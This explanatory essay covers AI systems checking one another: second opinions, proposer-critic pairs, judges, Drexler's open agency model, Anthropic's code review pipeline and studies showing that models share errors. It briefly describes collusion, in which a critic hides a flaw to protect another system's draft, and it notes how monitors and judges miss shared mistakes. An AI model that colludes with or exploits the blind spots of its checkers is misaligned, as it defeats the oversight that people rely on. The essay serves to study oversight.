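# Second opinions, competing systems and proposer-critic pairs in AI oversight

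## What it means for one AI system to check another

One AI system checks another when it helps decide whether the other's output is fit to use. It may answer the same question separately, offer a rival answer, or look for mistakes in a draft. Commercial products already use such arrangements, mostly for code and long reports. K. Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes on AI and nanotechnology, has argued that ordinary engineering leads to them.

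Most of these systems are language models, which are programs that continue text. Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text, adjusting it until it predicts the next word well, and then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. To answer, the model produces a short piece of text (a token, about three-quarters of an English word), adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Many products also let the model open files, run commands and search the web. A model that uses such tools to do its work is called an agent.

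The first stage of training uses examples of fluent language that aren't labeled true or false, according to OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). Large models rarely make mistakes in spelling or matching brackets, because these follow regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and a model that lacks the fact can still produce a well-formed date. Later grading often makes this worse. A test that counts only right answers gives a guessed birthday a 1-in-365 chance of a point and gives "I don't know" nothing, so developers who want high scores have a reason to build models that guess. The research paper behind the article, which has the same title, shows that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none.

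Researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It gave three different titles, all wrong. Someone who saw only one would have had little reason to doubt it, but comparing the three shows that at least two must be false.

People could catch many such errors by reading everything, but there is too much text to read. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's interface for software developers handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, a figure that probably includes both input and output. Even if only one token in a hundred belonged to an answer somebody ought to check, keeping up with this one company's traffic at 250 words a minute would take about a million people reading at once, day and night.

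Software teams met the problem early because many already required someone other than the author to review each change. They usually do this through pull requests, which are proposed changes that an author submits for review before anyone merges them. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, says this custom worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than Osmani needs to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, calls the result a bottleneck. Osmani has responded by having AI agents sort his incoming pull requests.

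### Proposers, critics and judges

A proposer is the AI system that produces the answer, plan, proof or code under review. A critic is an AI system that looks for errors in the proposer's output. A judge chooses between answers or decides whether a criticism is valid, and may be a person, a model, or a rule such as "take the majority answer". These terms describe roles, so the same model can write one draft and criticise another, and two copies of it can fill both roles at once.

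A second opinion is an answer to the same question from a system that has not seen the first answer. Product documentation uses the phrase more loosely. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, for instance, applies it to a critic that reads the main agent's plan or code and reports problems. Such a critic may be very useful, but it starts from the draft. If it finds no problems, that is usually weaker evidence that the draft is correct than a matching answer from a system that never saw it.

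Competing systems are systems whose outputs someone compares in order to use or reward only the preferred one.

### One refund, three arrangements

Suppose a company has bought a label printer and wants to return it 45 days after delivery. Clause 4 of the contract allows a full refund within 30 days of delivery. Clause 11, several pages later, adds that if the seller installs the machine, the 30 days start on the day of installation. The seller installed this printer 20 days after delivery, so only 25 days have passed and the company can still get a full refund. A proposer that stops reading at clause 4 will answer, clearly and confidently, that the company is 15 days too late.

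**Two separate answers.** The company asks two systems the same question and compares their answers. One stops at clause 4 and answers no, while the other finds clause 11 and answers yes. Neither output criticises the other, but the conflict is enough reason to check the contract before giving up on the money, though it doesn't show which answer is right. The systems can also disagree without either misreading the contract. If the question didn't state when the 45 days began, they may have counted from different dates.

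If both systems stop at clause 4, they both wrongly answer no, and the company becomes more confident in the mistake than it would be with one answer. Comparing only the conclusions can also hide bad reasoning. One system might misread clause 4 as allowing 60 days and answer yes, matching a system that worked out the dates correctly. The company gets this refund, but it may wrongly assume it has 60 days for its next purchase.

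Two systems each submit an answer with reasons, and a judge picks the one the company will act on. The judge might be the office manager or a third model. If one answer cites clause 11, a judge with access to the contract can look it up. The arrangement is effective mainly because confirming that a clause exists and applies is much less work than finding it among forty pages.

Much then depends on what the judge prefers. The wrong answer is short, quotes clause 4 exactly and ends in a simple subtraction, while the right answer requires the reader to keep two clauses and two dates in mind. A hurried judge may well choose the wrong one. If winning is rewarded, in training or through repeat business for the supplier, the systems come under pressure to produce whatever judges pick, and both correctness and polish help an answer get picked. If both answers are wrong, one still wins unless the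 rules let the judge reject both.

In a proposer-critic pair, only one system produces an answer. The proposer drafts the refusal based on clause 4, and the critic receives the draft, the contract and an instruction to find errors. A good critic reports that the draft never mentions clause 11, which moves the starting date. The company then knows where to look, which it would not learn from a bare disagreement. The critic's report can also identify bad reasoning behind a correct conclusion.

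A critic is most likely to miss omissions. Clause 4 does set a limit of 30 days, and 45 is more than 30, so a critic that checks the draft line by line will find no errors. The critic may also object to something correct, for example by claiming that a consumer-protection law overrides clause 4 when that law covers only private buyers. Even a correct objection may have no effect. GitHub's critic, for example, cannot edit files, and the main agent decides what to do with its feedback.

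Engineers have their own names for these arrangements. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* lists "parallel workflows", in which several agents work on independent tasks at once, and "evaluator-optimizer workflows", for output that needs repeated refinement. Commercial tools sometimes offer more than one pattern. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) announced two Microsoft features: Critique, which uses a proposer-critic pair, and Council, in which a judge model compares two separately written reports.

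None of the three arrangements helps if the parties later signed an amendment and nobody uploaded it. Every system then works from the same incomplete file, which will probably lead to a shared error, meaning a mistake that two systems both make or that one makes and the other misses. Error correlation measures how much more often two systems are wrong together than their separate error rates would produce by chance. If two systems each get one yes-or-no question in ten wrong, chance alone would make both wrong on about one question in a hundred. If both are in fact wrong on eight in a hundred, a second opinion exposes only two of the first system's ten errors.

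AI systems can share errors without any contact, whereas collusion is coordination between them to deceive the people who rely on them to check one another. In the refund case, a critic would be colluding if it found clause 11 and kept quiet to protect the proposer's draft. To the company, this would look the same as if the critic had missed the clause by mistake.

### Counting a critic's mistakes

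A miss is a real error that the critic does not report, and a false alarm is a report of an error that does not exist. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the critic reports.

Say a proposer summarises all of the company's contracts and makes ten errors. A critic reports twelve errors, but only six are real, so it has raised six false alarms and missed four real errors. Its precision is 6/12, or 50%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Telling the critic to report anything remotely doubtful will probably raise its recall and lower its precision, while telling it to report only what it can prove will do the reverse. According to Anthropic's *Best practices* guide for its coding agent, Claude Code, a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

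Precision is easier to measure than recall. Anyone with the contracts can check in an afternoon which of the twelve reports are correct. Measuring recall requires knowing about the four errors that nobody reported. Testers can plant errors in advance so that they know what to look for, but a company with an ordinary summary has no list of the errors in it.

The same terms apply to second opinions if each disagreement counts as a report that the first answer is wrong. A disagreement is a false alarm when the first answer was right and the second wrong. If both answers are wrong in the same way, there is no disagreement to report the error, so it is a miss.

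### Self-checks, fixed tests and training scores

The easiest way to imitate a critic is to ask the proposer, in the same session, whether it made a mistake. This can catch arithmetic errors or a forgotten part of the question. But a model's output depends on the text already in its session, known as its context. After the refusal, that context includes the claim that clause 4 governs the case and the argument for it. Lecture slides from UT Austin call agreement in this situation "the easy continuation".

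A fresh context is a new session in which a model sees the work under review but not the history that produced it. In Claude Code, a reviewer with a fresh context receives the changed lines of code and the criteria for judging them, but not the reasoning behind the change. A new context is useful because it is independent of earlier decisions, though the UT Austin slides note that it is not automatically smarter.

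By this standard, a model can critique its own work if it starts from a fresh context. But it still has the same training and probably the same gaps, which is why GitHub's tool picks a critic from a different family of models. A session running on Anthropic's Claude, for example, may get one of OpenAI's GPT models. A fresh context can also leave out information the critic needs. If the company mentioned early in the conversation that the seller had confirmed the installation date by phone, a critic without that exchange may flag the date as unsupported, and someone then has to resolve a needless query.

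A fixed test is a different kind of check, because no model takes part when it runs. A script compares an output with a condition somebody wrote beforehand, and it should give the same result each time for the same input. Programmers rely heavily on such tests. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a page that shows automated test results separately from reviewers' comments, and a project can require both before a merge. Claude Code can use a script as what Anthropic calls a "deterministic gate", which blocks the agent from finishing its turn until the script passes. After eight blocks in a row, however, the software lets the turn end.

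For the refund, a fixed test might subtract the delivery date from today's date and compare the result with 30. How well the draft is written would not affect the result. But the test would be wrong about many of the machines that the seller installs, because its writer left out clause 11. If a model wrote the test after reading the contract the same way the proposer did, the draft and the test would contain the same mistake, and a pass would be weak evidence that the draft is correct.

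A scoring model used only in training does not check the answers that the finished model gives to users. During training, developers often have a model produce many practice answers while a separate model, the scoring or reward model, gives each answer a number. The developers then adjust the first model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Good scoring may well make the finished model more careful with contracts in general, but the scoring model is not running when the company asks about its printer, so it cannot report that this answer overlooked clause 11. Similarly, two models in a training contest that rewards the winner of each round are competing systems only while the contest lasts, and afterwards the surviving model answers customers alone. If the developer instead keeps the scoring model running and uses it to choose among several answers to the refund question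 before the company sees one, the scoring model acts as a judge.

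## Why ordinary engineering leads to AI systems that check one another

Drexler's case for having AI systems check one another is part of a larger argument about where AI development is going. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes companies automating research and development piece by piece and ending up with a large collection of AI services, including services that develop new ones. At the time, many people who worried about very capable AI pictured a single system that would improve itself, make its own plans and carry them out. Drexler thought the collection of services could do anything useful that people wanted from such a system.

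Engineers already do a lot of checking. When they develop something complex, they commonly analyse the design by more than one method, compare rival proposals and ask independent reviewers to assess them. Sometimes they also have one team attack a design that another team defends. All of this requires people who are independent of one another. Drexler expected AI services to be able to fill these roles, however capable the systems became.

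His most detailed example is design engineering. An AI system would generate candidate designs, simulate them, score them against the client's objectives and constraints, and repeat. Designs that passed would then compete with other designs, and experience with the designs people built would inform later rounds. He proposed supervising AI systems in a similar way. If people worry that a capable AI system might make harmful plans, they can have comparably capable systems examine those plans, warn of problems and, if necessary, step in.

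Drexler doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs four:

1. People who build AI systems gain when those systems give better answers.
2. In complex work, several proposals, independent reviews and adversarial tests lead to better answers.
3. AI makes extra proposals and reviews cheap.
4. Checks work only if the checkers differ, so builders will make them differ.

If all four hold, AI systems will end up checking one another even where nobody is thinking about safety.

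### The open agency model

By 2023 language models could do many of the jobs that Drexler had expected to need separate systems. Drexler reworked the idea in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), where "agency" means something like an organisation rather than a single agent. People give a goal to generative models, which produce a range of plans. Critics evaluate the plans and help people choose one. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while monitors watch the results so that people can revise it. Producing extra plans takes little effort, because a language model can give many different outputs for one prompt, and most of them get thrown away anyway.

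He doesn't expect this everywhere. A single system may be the efficient choice for driving a car or playing a board game, where decisions follow one another quickly. The model fits work that people already divide among planners, managers and auditors, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and large software projects are closer to this kind of work than to driving.

Drexler's *Role Architectures* (2023) adds that no single proposal, evaluation or action should matter so much that one bad output ruins the whole project. People could then use models that usually do roughly what they want but occasionally make serious mistakes. His later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, similarly argues that trust should come from how a system's parts check one another and need not depend on every part being reliable.

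In that essay he also writes that AI systems with several components have become dominant, as he had expected. This is weaker support for his view than it might seem, because the components don't always check each other. When a model is connected to a search engine, for example, neither checks the other. A better test is whether companies pay for AI systems built to find mistakes in other AI systems' work.

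### How Anthropic reviews its code

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), a launch post from March, reports that the amount of code per engineer at the company tripled in a year. Review became the bottleneck, and reviewers skimmed many pull requests that needed a careful read.

Anthropic's Code Review product sends a team of agents to each new pull request. Some look for bugs in parallel. The agents then check the suspected bugs, discard the false ones, and rank the rest by severity. The developer receives one summary comment, plus comments on particular lines. Large changes get more agents and a deeper reading, and the average review takes about 20 minutes.

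By October the team that develops Claude Code had built this into a longer process. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post written with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, describes what happens to a typical change:

| Stage | Check | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Tests, a trial build and a style check | Scripts that Claude runs |
| Before the pull request | A reading of the changed lines in a fresh context | A second agent |
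| On the pull request | Required tests on several platforms | Scripts |
| On the pull request | A bug hunt, with a vote on each finding | Several Claude agents |
| On the pull request | A separate security review | Claude |
| On the pull request | Approval | Nobody, one person or two, depending on the risk |
| At the merge | The tests again, on the latest version of the code | Scripts |
| After the merge | Use inside Anthropic, then a gradual release | Staff, early users, the author and the engineer on call |

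A failed test blocks the merge, as does an unresolved finding from the bug hunt or the security review. If a bad change gets through anyway, the team can switch off the new feature or undo the change.

The AI reviewers mostly check work produced by AI. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

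The Claude Code team has reason to want better code, because its own engineers have to repair whatever breaks. Wang describes human time as the scarce resource, including both the time people spend reviewing code and the time they spend fixing what bad code breaks. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks how many people approve each change and how long it waits for them. If reverts or incidents go up, the team concludes that it has only moved the work from reviewing to repairing.

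Drexler's argument depends on this kind of builder. The incentive is weaker when the mistake harms someone else. A supplier of contract summaries might overlook a clause that costs the client money three years later, and might never hear about it. Competition may not help. Drexler himself warned in 2019 that it can favour appealing advice over good advice.

Even in software, builders can neglect benefits that they don't measure. Wang says code review both finds problems before release and helps the team understand its own code. AI reviewers can do much of the first job without doing the second. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the product's code. Counting reverts would not show whether this is a problem until somebody needed to understand the code and didn't.

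### Did the reviews improve the code?

After Anthropic introduced its AI reviewers, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. On its own, this shows only that there is more commenting. A system that reads nearly every change and reports what it finds will raise the figure even if the bugs are trivial or later tests would have caught them.

Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Most were probably at least reasonable, although a busy engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. In its data, 84% of changes over 1,000 lines got findings, with an average of 7.5 issues per change. For changes under 50 lines, 31% got findings, and the average was 0.5.

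The launch post gives two examples of what the reviewers can catch. In one, an engineer changed a single line in a production service, the kind of edit that normally gets a quick approval. The reviewer flagged it as critical because it would have broken authentication, the step that establishes who a user is. The engineer fixed it before the merge and said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it on their own. In the other, an early customer, TrueNAS, was reworking the encryption code in its open-source software. The reviewer found an older bug in adjacent code that silently wiped a store of encryption keys at every sync. Anthropic chose both examples for a product launch, so they don't show how often the system catches such bugs.

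The October figures are closer to what a builder cares about. From June to September, the number of merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 50 of them. If the number of changes had doubled and the revert rate had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have merged 2,000 changes in September and reverted 60, so the number of reverts would have risen slightly even though each change was much less likely to be reverted.

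We can't attribute all of the drop in the rate to the AI reviewers. Anthropic had no comparison group, and its process also includes tests, staged releases and human approval. The models that write the code may also have improved over the summer. Engineers sometimes fix a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it, and a count of reverts leaves those fixes out. I still expect that careful review accounts for some of the drop, but these figures don't show how much.

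They are also relevant to only part of Drexler's claim. The process has many reviewers, but no standard step in which several agents write competing versions of a change and somebody picks the best. Microsoft's Council feature, which compares two separately written reports, is closer to his design example.

### What another review costs

Anthropic said in March that a review generally costs a customer $15 to $25, depending on the size and complexity of the change. At $120 an hour, $20 buys ten minutes of an engineer's time, which is enough to skim a large change but not to study it. According to *Role Architectures*, AI checks are generally cheap because a new role for a model may need only a new prompt, and a cross-check uses processor time instead of salaried time. Even if a role needs extra training, the developer can spread the cost over every copy of the model that performs it.

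Reviews become expensive in large numbers, though. Anthropic keeps much of its code in one large shared repository, separate from Claude Code's. The number of changes merged there each day rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. At $20 each, reviewing 30,000 changes would cost $600,000 a day. Anthropic presumably pays less than its customers do, and trivial changes get a lighter review, but a company with that many changes will think about which ones deserve a full review. The product lets customers set a monthly spending limit and choose which repositories it covers.

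A builder deciding whether to add another review can compare its cost, including the time spent on its comments, with the expected cost of the bugs that only it would catch. Say the review costs $20, an engineer spends $10 worth of time on the comments, and an escaped bug costs $3,000 on average. The review pays for itself if, in more than one change in a hundred, it catches a bug that every other check would miss.

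Cheap reviewers can also create work for each other. InfoQ describes a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's critique of the process, the team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. One of paddo's own pull requests also went through repeated rounds, each of which found more bugs in how the program handled refunds. Fixes from the previous round may have introduced some of them.

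So extra reviews are cheap enough for builders to buy many of them, which the argument depends on, but not an unlimited number. The engineer's time they take still costs as much as ever.

### Do the reviewers differ?

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that builders will make their checkers differ. According to paddo, every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude, including the agents that vote on whether a finding is real. Paddo writes that five Claudes would therefore share any blind spot Claude has.

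Drexler's 2019 report proposed a collection of diverse AI services as an alternative to a scenario in which AI development produces powerful agents with the same knowledge and objectives. Other writers had argued that such agents would be effectively equivalent, so nobody could rely on one to check another. The diversity of Drexler's services was supposed to avoid this problem. But a few companies then trained a few very general models, and each company runs many identical copies. Some critics conclude that AI has become much more unified than Drexler expected. His defenders answer that copies doing separate, limited jobs still don't act as one agent. Drexler has acknowledged that he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that language models did not turn out that way.

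Drexler says the open agency model describes roles and the relationships between them, but leaves open which systems fill the roles. One large model could in principle fill them all. In *Role Architectures*, he asks why anyone would bother with separate roles if a single model can do everything. He answers that the same model can help design the roles and then fill each of them, so people can get the benefits of separation with little extra effort. By 2025, in *AI Prospects*, he was describing even the generalist as a specialised role.

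The reply works for some kinds of error. Suppose Claude writes a payment program and, halfway through, forgets that the customer asked for refunds in the original currency. A second copy with a fresh context and the customer's instructions may well notice. An agent that only looks for security holes may also find one that the model writing the code missed while concentrating on something else. The authentication bug in the launch post shows that a Claude system can usefully check work at a company where Claude writes much of the code. Checks can therefore work even when the same model does the writing and the checking.

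Separate roles help less when the model has learned something false. If Claude has wrongly learned that a payment service never sends the same confirmation twice, it will write a program that can count a refund twice. A reviewer that has learned the same thing will miss the bug, even with a different role and a fresh context. Telling the reviewer to be sceptical might prompt it to look up the service's documentation, but it has no particular reason to check this point rather than many others.

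paddo has some evidence that the problem arises in practice. In paddo's tests on real changes from a working code base, Anthropic's Opus model failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction in all four of its runs. On another change, no model from any company succeeded.

paddo normally has Claude review a change and then has a second company's model review it too. In the logs for five weeks there were 51 such second reviews of a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them the second model found at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and in 29 it found a serious one. The serious bugs included a refund counted twice after a payment request timed out, which two different models found independently, and a flaw that let one user read another user's files.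 About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

These numbers are rough, as paddo says. Claude did its reviews at medium effort, 12 of the 29 serious cases came from one large pull request, and some of the bugs may have appeared in edits made between the two reviews. The comparison also has no second Claude review of the same changes as a control, so we can't tell how many of these bugs another Claude would have found. Given the consistent failures in paddo's tests, I think a different model probably does find bugs that another Claude would miss, but the logs aren't enough to work out how many.

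Whether builders will act on this depends on whether they can see which bugs their reviewers miss. In the earlier example, an extra review is worth paying for only if it catches a new bug in more than one change in a hundred. Another copy of the first reviewer might do so only once in two hundred changes, because it mostly misses the same bugs. A different model, perhaps a worse one overall, might do so twice in a hundred. A builder who knew these rates would pay for the different model and skip the copy. But a bug that every reviewer misses leaves no record until something breaks, so a builder with five agreeing copies may reasonably think the code is in good shape.

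Anthropic has a way round this. According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test for its reviewer and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score improves. An incident is usually a bug that got past all the checks, so these tests should favour a reviewer with different blind spots. Anthropic may still have commercial reasons not to depend on a competitor's model, but other builders don't. GitHub's critic comes from a different model family than the main agent, and Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, advises programmers to get a review from a second family as well.

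The Claude Code team has diversified in another way, by combining models with scripts, people and a gradual release, which fail for different reasons. A script that tests refunds will catch a double refund even if Claude's assumptions about payment services are wrong, provided whoever wrote the test thought of that case. This is a form of the diversity that Drexler had in mind, though not diversity among AI systems. It gives less protection in work such as legal research or strategic planning, where nobody can test an answer by running it.

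### What builders will do and what they should do

Drexler predicts that companies will keep building AI as services that compete with and criticise one another, and he recommends that they do. He considers it fortunate that his prediction and recommendation agree, since people adopt safety measures more readily when these fit the way they already work.

The prediction has done fairly well in software. Anthropic says its reviewers catch bugs and save engineers time, which would also be reasons for a company with no interest in AI safety to use them. Because Anthropic does have that interest, GitHub and Microsoft are better examples of checking as an ordinary product feature. But commercial reasons can lead to a different arrangement from the one Drexler recommends, and not only in the models used.

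*Role Architectures* leaves the choice between plans to people, with AI systems supporting them, but some engineers have reduced the human role in reviewing code. When Anthropic launched its code review product in March, it said that people would still decide whether to approve a pull request, and its *Code Review* documentation tells customers that findings neither approve nor block a change. By October the Claude Code team was letting open findings block a merge, and a program that sorts changes by risk could let some changes through without human approval. The shortage of human time that made AI reviewers attractive also gave the team a reason to remove people from some approvals. The team still requires a person to approve changes to risky parts of the code, such as billing and the automatic updater, and paddo reports that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Bronsdon has gone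 further and no longer reads code, except in truly critical systems.

This is probably fine for a small change to a settings menu, where a mistake does little harm and the team can undo it in minutes. The same reasoning is less reassuring if the harm falls on outsiders or takes years to appear, because then the builder would not learn from reverts or incidents that it had removed too many people.

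Others reject the recommendation because they think that if a task is hard enough to need an extremely capable planner, the planner will be dangerous by itself, even if other systems do the rest of the work. Drexler replies that the planner's plans do nothing until critic systems have examined them and people have chosen one, and that collusion among the systems will be difficult under conditions he sets out. This assumes that the critics can recognise a harmful plan from a system at least as capable as they are. Copies of the planner may be capable enough, but they may also have learned the same mistakes.

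## Second opinions and how much agreement between models shows

When two AI systems agree about whether a company can still return its label printer, the value of the second answer depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

### What independence would buy

Two checkers are independent if one missing an error doesn't change the chance that the other misses it. Say each checker misses a share p of the errors in a stack of contracts. If they are independent, the second also misses a share p of the errors that got past the first, so both miss p² of the total. With p at 20%, one checker misses 200 errors in every 1,000, two together miss 40, and three together miss 8. Three such checkers would therefore miss fewer errors than a single checker with a 1% miss rate, which would miss 10.

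Real checkers tend to find the same errors hard. Their correlation, r, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. To see what it does to the joint miss rate, give each checker a 1 for every error it misses and a 0 for every error it catches. The average score is then p, and the variance of a score that is always 0 or 1 is p(1 − p). The covariance of the two checkers' scores is the share of errors that both miss minus the p² that both would miss by chance. Correlation is covariance divided by variance, which gives

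share both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

For two checkers that each miss 20% of errors:

| Correlation | Errors both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 16% |

The last column is (1 − p)(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.8, the second checker catches about one in six of the errors the first missed, though it takes as many resources to run as the first.

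If the checkers have different error rates, the formula needs both. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of one checker that is wrong 10% of the time and another that is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.5% of cases, but the overlap could be as high as 5% if the weaker checker also makes every error the better one makes. The two accuracy scores alone therefore don't show how useful a second opinion is.

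For larger groups, researchers often convert the correlation into an effective number of opinions:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

If N independent estimates each have variance v, their average has variance v/N. If every pair correlates at r, the average has variance v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, the same as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent estimates. Ten opinions that correlate at 0.3 are therefore equivalent to 2.7 independent ones. A thousand are equivalent to only 3.3, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r.

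The formula assumes that all opinions are equally reliable, every pair is equally correlated, and the group's answer is their average. It doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, which depends on how often more than half the group is wrong at once. If one member is much better than the others, its answer alone may be more accurate than the group's.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

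Engineers relied on independence between programs long before they had AI systems to consult. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority output. A two-program variant helped control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310. Advocates calculated the reliability of such systems by assuming that the versions would fail independently.

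*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of that assumption. Students at two American universities, told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs for a simple missile-defence problem. The programs read simulated radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

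The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if failures were independent, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so they did not come from one university's teaching.

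One of these faults concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can test this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. One affected program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The specification was clear. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places. They also suggested that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

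Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than its advocates had calculated, not that it was useless. Their programs were short, and they warned that the result might not extend to other problems. Some advocates attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

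Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Using 23 models and three programming languages, they made 69 attempts, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against an expected 115. The most common fault again involved geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

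Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues grouped the 48 programs into every possible trio, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all single-program failures. But the worst trios failed on 419 inputs, which can only happen when at least two of the three members are wrong on the same input.

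The pattern also appears outside missile defence. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Their failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Ordinary users are also least likely to check these cases.

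### Models that choose the same wrong answer

When two systems fail on the same input, comparing their outputs exposes the problem unless both give the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

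Models can easily agree more often than random picking would predict, because people who write such questions try to make some wrong options tempting. That doesn't explain all of the agreement, since models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture matched more often. One Google model and one from a company called Writer, between which Kim and colleagues knew of no public link, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both for a second opinion would have gained almost nothing.

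More accurate models also matched more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They calculated how far two models' agreement exceeded what chance would produce given their accuracy, as a fraction of the most it could have exceeded chance. Among 130 models, the more capable ones were more alike on this measure, even though every comparison was between models from different developers. Both studies used models that are now old, so neither shows whether the trend has continued.

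Shared mistakes also distort judging. Suppose a judge model wrongly treats every refund period as starting on delivery. It will mark down a correct answer that starts the period at installation and approve an answer that makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each of several companies as a judge, with its answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

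Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but that model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the right answers were known. The same judge marked 67% of a large Llama model's answers as correct, and that model scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions. All nine judges tended to give a model better marks than its accuracy warranted when its mistakes resembled their own.

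A judge model can show what people usually call a preference for similar models because it misses the mistakes it shares with them. It need not recognise a related model or like a familiar style. Forbidding a model from judging its own answers therefore solves only part of the problem. A judge comparing two reports, as in Microsoft's Council, could favour the one whose errors it shares even if neither report came from its own developer.

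### Asking again, rewording and changing models

Someone who wants a more independent second opinion can ask the same model again, change the prompt, switch to another model or supply different information. Asking the same model again is the easiest option, but the evidence that it helps is poor.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested how much averaging repeated answers helps on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how many golf balls would fill a bus. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models and measured each error in powers of ten. Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, because a model tended to make a similar error each time it answered a question. If the true answer is a billion and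 a model's answers cluster around ten million, their average will also be about ten million. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906 across the questions, which makes thirty answers equivalent to 1.10 independent ones.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more varied, spread the estimates out but changed the error of their average by about 1% at most. The models in this study were fairly small and had extended reasoning turned off. Asking a model the same question several times should help more when its mistakes are erratic, such as occasional slips in a long calculation.

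Changing the prompt doesn't do much better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left that figure almost unchanged. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, perhaps because they reasoned their way to the same mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made almost no difference to which tests a program failed.

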